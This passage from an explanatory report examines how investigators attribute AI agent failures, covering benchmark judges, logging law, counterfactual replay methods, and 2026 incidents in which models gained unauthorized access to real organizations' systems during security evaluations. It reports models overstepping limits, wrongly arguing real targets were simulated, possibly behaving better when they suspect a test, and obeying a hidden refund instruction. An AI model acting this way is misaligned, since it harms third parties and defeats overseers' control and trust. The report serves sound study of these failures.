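The judge blamed the customer for about half of the failures when GLM-5.2 was the agent and about a fifth when Qwen was, although J-tau's default customer is the same model whichever agent it talks to. An agent's questions may lead a customer into a mistake or help prevent one, so the rate of "user error" may partly depend on the agent. The judge may also have been inconsistent, and a single label can't show when both sides contributed to a failure.

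The test can also be at fault. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the instructions didn't specify which of several payment cards the customer wanted to use, so the agent had to guess, and the test counted a wrong guess as the agent's failure. In another Japanese version, made mostly by machine translation, the judge attributed 54 of GLM-5.2's 86 retail failures to the test. The tool descriptions were in Japanese, but the tools still required English inputs.

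A second study, *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), reports far fewer user errors. It gave simulated customers emotions such as anger or anxiety. In 6,961 failed runs, the researchers flagged 449 customer messages that might contradict the instructions, and an AI judge confirmed 124 as errors, fewer than one for every 50 failed runs. The difference from J-tau probably has more to do with definitions and languages than with emotions. Singh and colleagues counted messages that departed from the instructions, whereas J-tau's judge had to assign a cause to every failure. Yano and colleagues also suspect that their simulated customer follows its guidelines less faithfully in Japanese than in English.

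Neither rate can be applied to real people. A script defines a simulated customer's request, but a real customer may be vague, change their mind or remember the request differently after the damage. To establish that Costa made the mistake, an investigator would need evidence from before the failure of what she intended, such as an order confirmation or an earlier email. The simulations also cover only what the customer says and does during the conversation. A log of the conversation might not include something the customer did earlier that contributed to the failure, such as leaving the token in a file at PocketOS.

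### What the law requires, and what full logs cost

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organizations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, so an agent that manages car rental bookings would usually fall outside the rule. For most high-risk systems, the Act gives the logs' purposes, such as identifying risks and monitoring operation, but does not list the fields they must contain. A company could therefore keep logs that show a failure but omit the decision that caused it, as Zhu and Pu's reduced records did.

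The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2, 2027 at the latest, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Whether the logging duty covers a failure in late 2026 depends on whether that proposal is adopted. Separate rules require providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. In 2025 a draft code of practice asked them to include a root-cause analysis, but Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU had not said what information the analysis should use.

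Full logs also create a privacy risk. A support agent's trace may contain names, addresses, payment details and private messages, and anyone who breaks into the archive gets all of them. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and keeping complete ones for a limited period, which would be extended if an investigation begins or the agent does risky work such as making purchases. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with some approved business customers to store nothing by default. Thirty days would be long enough to investigate a failure that is noticed quickly, such as a database deleted in nine seconds, but too short for an error that nobody notices until the annual accounts.

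Redaction can also destroy the evidence. Zhu and Pu replaced every hidden value with the same word, which made it impossible to see whether two steps referred to the same record. A company could instead give each customer and order a consistent code, so that Ana Costa is "customer 17" throughout the trace. The codes would hide her name but preserve the links between decisions and records. But if the agent had confused two customers both named Ana Costa, the codes would hide the reason for the mistake, and an investigator would need the original log.

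## Can rerunning an agent show whether the user or the agent caused the failure?

Anyone who traces a failure by reading the log has to guess what would have happened if one step had gone differently, and both people and language models often guess wrong. With an AI agent, investigators can sometimes find out by replaying the run, which means restarting a recorded run from a chosen point with one thing changed or nothing changed. For example, a company can rerun an agent on a copy of the same database with a clearer instruction, whereas nobody could repeat Jean Bookout's drive down the exit ramp with different software in her car.

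### How a replay works

Take the earlier hypothetical case of an agent that deletes the live customer database instead of old data, and suppose that the user's instruction was vague and the agent's permissions were broad. An investigator could proceed like this:

1. Choose a decision to test, such as the agent's choice of database, and restore everything as it was just before. This includes the conversation, the agent's standing instructions, its tools and a copy of the data.
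2. Let the agent continue many times with nothing changed, and count the deletions.
3. Restore the same state, change one thing, and let the agent continue many times again. The change could be to the instruction, the permissions, a tool's result or the model.
4. Compare the two failure rates.

The unchanged reruns are necessary because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same agent may delete the database in one run and ask for confirmation in the next. If 30 of 100 unchanged reruns end in a deletion, one changed rerun without a deletion is almost no evidence that the change made a difference, because 70 of the unchanged reruns also end without one. Even 100 reruns give only a rough estimate of the deletion rate, which in this example is probably between 22% and 40%.

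Changing only one thing in a rerun can be difficult. If the agent has already moved some files because of the vague instruction, and the investigator then rewrites the instruction, the agent continues in a situation that its history doesn't explain. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that measuring the full effect of such an event requires restarting before it happened, or changing the history and the surroundings together. The apparent source of a message also matters. They cite an experiment in which models explicitly corrected wrong claims from their own reasoning 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the same words were presented as coming from a user, a tool or a memory.

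### Causal Agent Replay

The most explicit version of the method comes from Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, who writes a run as:

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

Here sₖ is the agent's state at step k, meaning its instructions, tool descriptions and message history. Its action aₖ is drawn from π(· | sₖ), the probabilities the model gives to the possible actions in that state. The tool then returns the result oₖ. The outcome y is a score from 0 to 1, for example 1 if the database is gone and 0 if it isn't.

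An intervention changes one of these items and lets the agent decide everything after it afresh. Shah defines five:

| Operation | What the investigator changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| do_resample | Nothing, but the model makes the decision again | See how often it would choose the live database |
| do_action | The agent's action | Make it ask for confirmation |
| do_observation | The tool's result | Return a clearly labeled list of databases |
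| do_context | The history | Replace the vague instruction with a clear one |
| do_policy | The model, from that step on | Let another model take over |

Permissions have no operation of their own. An investigator could imitate narrower ones with do_observation, by having the tool refuse the deletion.

To find the step that mattered most, Shah keeps the recorded actions before a step, has the model make that decision again, and runs forward many times. The complication is that everything after that step changes as well. In one of his examples, a customer's message contains hidden instructions to give a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent decides on a refund in 40% of reruns and always issues it once it has decided:

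| Where the rerun starts | Reruns ending in a refund |
|---|---:|
| Looking up the order | 40% |
| Deciding on the refund | 40% |
| Issuing the refund | 100% |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% |

The lookup seems to matter as much as the decision, but only because every rerun from the lookup includes a new decision. Shah therefore picks the latest step from which rerunning the agent still makes a statistically detectable difference, and calls it the point of commitment. In this case, that step is the decision.

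This rule is useful for finding where a safeguard could still have stopped the failure, but it can't settle a dispute between a user and a maker by itself. It applies only to the agent's own steps, so it can never select the user's message. To test the message, the investigator has to edit it with do_context. The result can also depend on the number of reruns. If the agent backs out of issuing the refund 2% of the time, 20 reruns from that step will probably all end in a refund, and the rule will select the decision. A thousand reruns would include about 20 without a refund, which is enough to detect a difference, so the rule would select the later step instead.

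Shah tested the method only on small artificial systems whose causes he had planted. In one, the method correctly identified the middle of three steps as decisive. In another, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and the method attributed 0.44 and 0.45 of the effect to those steps, close to the correct 0.455 each. The demonstrations used imitation tools that could do no damage. These results show that the arithmetic works when the model of the run is right, but Shah did not test how well the method finds causes in real failures.

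Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, tried a related method on more realistic tasks, such as programming and medical web searches. A language model proposed three corrections for each step of a failed run, and a step counted as responsible if any of them turned the failure into a success. This repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, but only the programming tests, which accounted for 201 of the repairs, used actual re-execution. For the rest, the researchers relied on a prediction of what would have happened, which has the same weakness as judging from a transcript. A successful correction also doesn't prove that the step was the original mistake, because inserting the right answer near the end can rescue a run that went wrong at the beginning.

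Some companies already divide failures in this way to decide what to repair. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for food delivery. When the agent fails, an external language model attributes the fault either to the agent's model or to its written procedures, tools or surrounding software. The developers use only the model errors for training, cutting each conversation at the first wrong decision and adding a corrected one. Over five rounds, the rate of bad conversations fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. This suggests that the diagnoses were useful overall, but it doesn't show whether each one was correct. *CARE* also doesn't list the customer as a possible source of failure.

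### Splitting an effect between two causes

In the database example, both the vague instruction and the broad permissions may have contributed. To separate them, the investigator reruns the agent in all four combinations. Suppose these are the results (the numbers are invented):

| Instruction | Permissions | Reruns with a deletion |
|---|---|---:|
| Clear | Narrow | 0% |
| Vague | Narrow | 0% |
| Clear | Broad | 2% |
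| Vague | Broad | 30% |

The vague instruction adds nothing if the permissions are narrow, but 28 points if they are broad. How much of the 30 points is due to the instruction therefore depends on which change comes first. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the gains of a joint effort, averages over the possible orders:

- If the instruction becomes vague first, it adds 0 points, and the broad permissions then add 30.
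- If the permissions become broad first, they add 2 points, and the vague instruction then adds 28.

The instruction's share is (0 + 28) ÷ 2 = 14 points and the permissions' share is (30 + 2) ÷ 2 = 16 points, which add up to the full 30.

These shares don't mean that the user deserves 47% of the blame and the deployer 53%. The reruns would give the instruction 14 points whether the user had been warned about vague instructions or had copied the wording from the product's own manual. A court or an employer would treat those two cases very differently, just as the Florida jury in Benavides looked at how far each party's conduct had fallen short.

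The shares also don't show how many deletions each repair would prevent. Narrowing the permissions would prevent all of them, although the permissions' share is only 16 of every 30. Clarifying the instruction would prevent 28 of every 30. The numbers prevented add up to more than 30 because most of the deletions need both conditions, so either repair would prevent them.

Those figures are more useful for a deletion that has already happened. If a clear instruction would have prevented 28 of 30 such deletions, there is about a 93% chance that it would have prevented this one. This assumes that a clear instruction never causes a deletion that a vague one would have avoided, and that nothing in the trace sets this run apart from the other 29.

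The investigator can add the model as a third factor by repeating the four combinations with a different model. Suppose the other model deletes the database in 4% of reruns when the instruction is vague and the permissions are broad, and never otherwise. The three changes can be made in six possible orders, and the average shares are 10 points for the instruction, 11 for the permissions and 9 for the model.

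The instruction's share has fallen from 14 points to 10, although the user did nothing differently. The model's share also depends on the comparison model. If the second model deleted the database as often as the first in every combination, the model's share would be zero, even though a model deleted the database in every failed run. A maker could therefore make its model look harmless by comparing it with an equally dangerous one. An investigator should name the comparison model and explain why it is a reasonable alternative, as they would for an alternative car design.

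### Does the rerun start from the same place?

All of this assumes that the investigator has restored the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether a copy that looks perfect is good enough. They used 24 saved states from a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, in either 5% or 20% of calls. A program with fixed rules replaced the language model, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment.

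| How the run continued | Differed from the live run, 5% failures | Differed from the live run, 20% failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole run repeated with the same random seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Saved state restored | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Saved state and position in the random stream restored | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

A computer usually takes its "random" numbers in order from a long sequence determined by a seed. The saved states matched in every recorded detail, but they left out the program's position in this sequence, so tool failures occurred at different moments in the restored runs than in the original. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored the position as well, every run matched.

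The investigator has to compare an unchanged rerun with the original run. Comparing the restored copies only with one another would not have revealed the problem, because all five copies of each state started from the same wrong position and agreed in all 24 cases. Comparing only final results can also miss the problem. In this experiment the final result never differed, because the program retried failed calls until they worked. The researchers did not measure whether differences between the rerun and the original run would change what a language model does.

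Reruns can show roughly how often an agent deletes a database even if the tool failures come at different moments than in the original run, as long as they are equally common. An exact match matters more if the agent seems to have improvised after one particular error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a more basic problem in a second environment. When they copied the saved database files back into place, the software kept using the version in its memory and gave no error message.

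The language model is harder to restore than its surroundings. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model on another company's servers, none of the four answers they could compare matched the original. On a system they controlled, all 34 did. Four is a small sample, but such differences have a known cause. Shah explains that a busy server processes many requests together, and the size of the group can slightly change how numbers are rounded, which may be enough to change a word and everything after it.

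Many reruns can average out this kind of variation, but only if the maker hasn't changed or withdrawn the model. An investigator who uses the successor may be testing a product that the maker has already fixed, in which case a rerun without the failure would be weak evidence about what caused the original one.

### Test setup or model?

A group of incidents in the summer of 2026 shows what replay can add to a real dispute. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The models had been doing security exercises that required them to find hidden data on a practice target. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

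The test setup had several faults. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. None of the instructions listed which systems the models could use. One practice target had nearly the same name as a real company. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. On this account, the models acted on a false belief that the test's designers had given them.

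Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) tests that account with reruns and partly withdraws it. If a false belief was responsible, evidence that the systems were real should have made the models stop. It mostly didn't stop Claude Mythos 5. At one decision point, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% when the evidence was stronger, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an unmistakable statement that the system was real stopped it from following its original plan every time.

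The three incidents that Anthropic studied closely did not have the same explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 already knew that the company it had found was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise. Anthropic changed the record in several ways and counted the reruns in which the model still acted against the company's system:

| Change to the record | Model acted against the system |
|---|---:|
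| None | 69% |
| Added evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| Added a notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Added an instruction from the operator not to access it | 0% |

For this model, a missing instruction was probably a but-for cause, but the choice of model mattered too. When Anthropic reran a key decision from the same incident, Opus 4.7 held back on its next turn about 17% of the time, while the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 82% of the time. Either a clearer instruction or a more cautious model would probably have prevented the incident.

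Newer models did not always do better. In a replay of another incident, Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% of the time and Claude Opus 5 almost never did, though both are newer than the original model. A maker that says its latest model would not have made the same mistake should therefore test it on that failure. Even then, the replay starts from the original model's actions, which the new model might never have taken.

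Anthropic also found that the position of an instruction strongly affects the result. When it reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task just before a harmful action, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. When three of the model's own turns separated the reminder from the action, it stopped in 40%. An investigator who adds a clear instruction just before the decision will therefore probably overestimate what the user could have achieved with one at the start. The fair test is to reword the user's instructions where they originally appeared.

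In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published between the two accounts, Anthropic blames both the setup and the models, and recommends writing limits as instructions instead of claims. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection turns out to be open, whereas the claim "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and the model may then doubt what else is real.

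### The model that stopped

A single run can mislead someone into thinking that a model respects limits once it understands the situation. The third model, an unreleased one that Anthropic used for research, eventually recognized the name of a real company, declared the company outside the exercise and stopped. But when Anthropic restarted it at that moment and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns.

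The model's belief about whether the system was real clearly mattered in this case. It never backed off when a fictional company's name replaced the real one, and it always backed off when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the system was real. As a control, they also tried a neutral opening, which raised the rate of backing off to 14%. This shows that adding text can change the model's behavior even if the text doesn't say whether the system is real.

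Anthropic thinks the model may have stopped by luck, but the 5.5% figure does not prove it. The investigators chose this moment because the model had stopped there, and a long run offers many chances to stop. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions depended heavily on its earlier ones, as the fading effect of the reminders suggests, it might never have stopped. Anthropic could not say which was more likely.

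In either case, the trace is the evidence that the model stopped, and the reruns show how reliably it would stop again. Likewise, an agent that deletes a database in only 1% of reruns may still have deleted the one in dispute, and a rate of 90% would not prove a deletion that the log doesn't show.

Two other tests of this model suggest that the setup contributed to the failure. The model's original target had shut down automatically partway through the exercise, leaving it with a task it could not finish. When Anthropic gave it a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it gave up in every rerun within four turns of discovering the shutdown. When reruns started later, while the model was working out whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them. An exit would have worked best before the model committed to another plan.

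When a failure is traced to the model, the maker's training choices may be part of the cause. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early exercises meant to teach it to respect limits. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable, and now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and continued training it with a broader set of such exercises. On a scale where 10 is worst, the copy's median score for biased reasoning was 2, compared with 4 for the released model. This is also a kind of replay, in which the training changes. It is reasonable evidence that the choice of training contributed to the behavior, although Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

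### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem that July, though it had allowed internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. AISI found no resulting harm.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5. The tenth was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those rates, 21% and 3%, suggest that the choice of model made a large difference. But the comparison is less certain because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online, so one bad run may have led to others.

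AISI had also made mistakes in some of the instructions, which led the agents to believe wrongly that they could not solve the exercise within its limits. This may have encouraged them to look for solutions outside those limits. The mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) reported on simulated versions of the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that Mythos 5 often justified its actions by arguing, invalidly, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less markedly. These findings count against blaming either one unusual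 model or an innocent misunderstanding. They don't excuse the setup, and AISI (2026) accepts that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

A model rerun in a simulation may recognize that it is in one and behave differently, and this weakness is hard to remove. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%, and only after writing that the environment was simulated. The newer models' lower rates could reflect better training or a tendency to behave better when they think they are being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Rerunning the same simulation would not settle the question, because each rerun would also be a test.

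### Who can check a replay?

Most of the figures on the first group of incidents come from Anthropic, which made the models and ran the tests. Blaming its partner's faulty environment would have been convenient for Anthropic, so its conclusion that the models were also at fault is more believable than the opposite conclusion would have been. But Anthropic still chose which moments to restart and which changes to try. Another Claude model supplied the tool results in the longer reruns, and language models graded most of the outcomes. Anthropic trusts the differences between conditions more than the exact rates, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both conditions about equally.

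An outsider could not easily repeat the work, because one of the models was never released and another was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has therefore signed an agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with the option to extend. METR gets access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic does not say whether METR can rerun the models, which it would need to do to check the replay results independently. AISI also said that it intended to have METR review its own incident.
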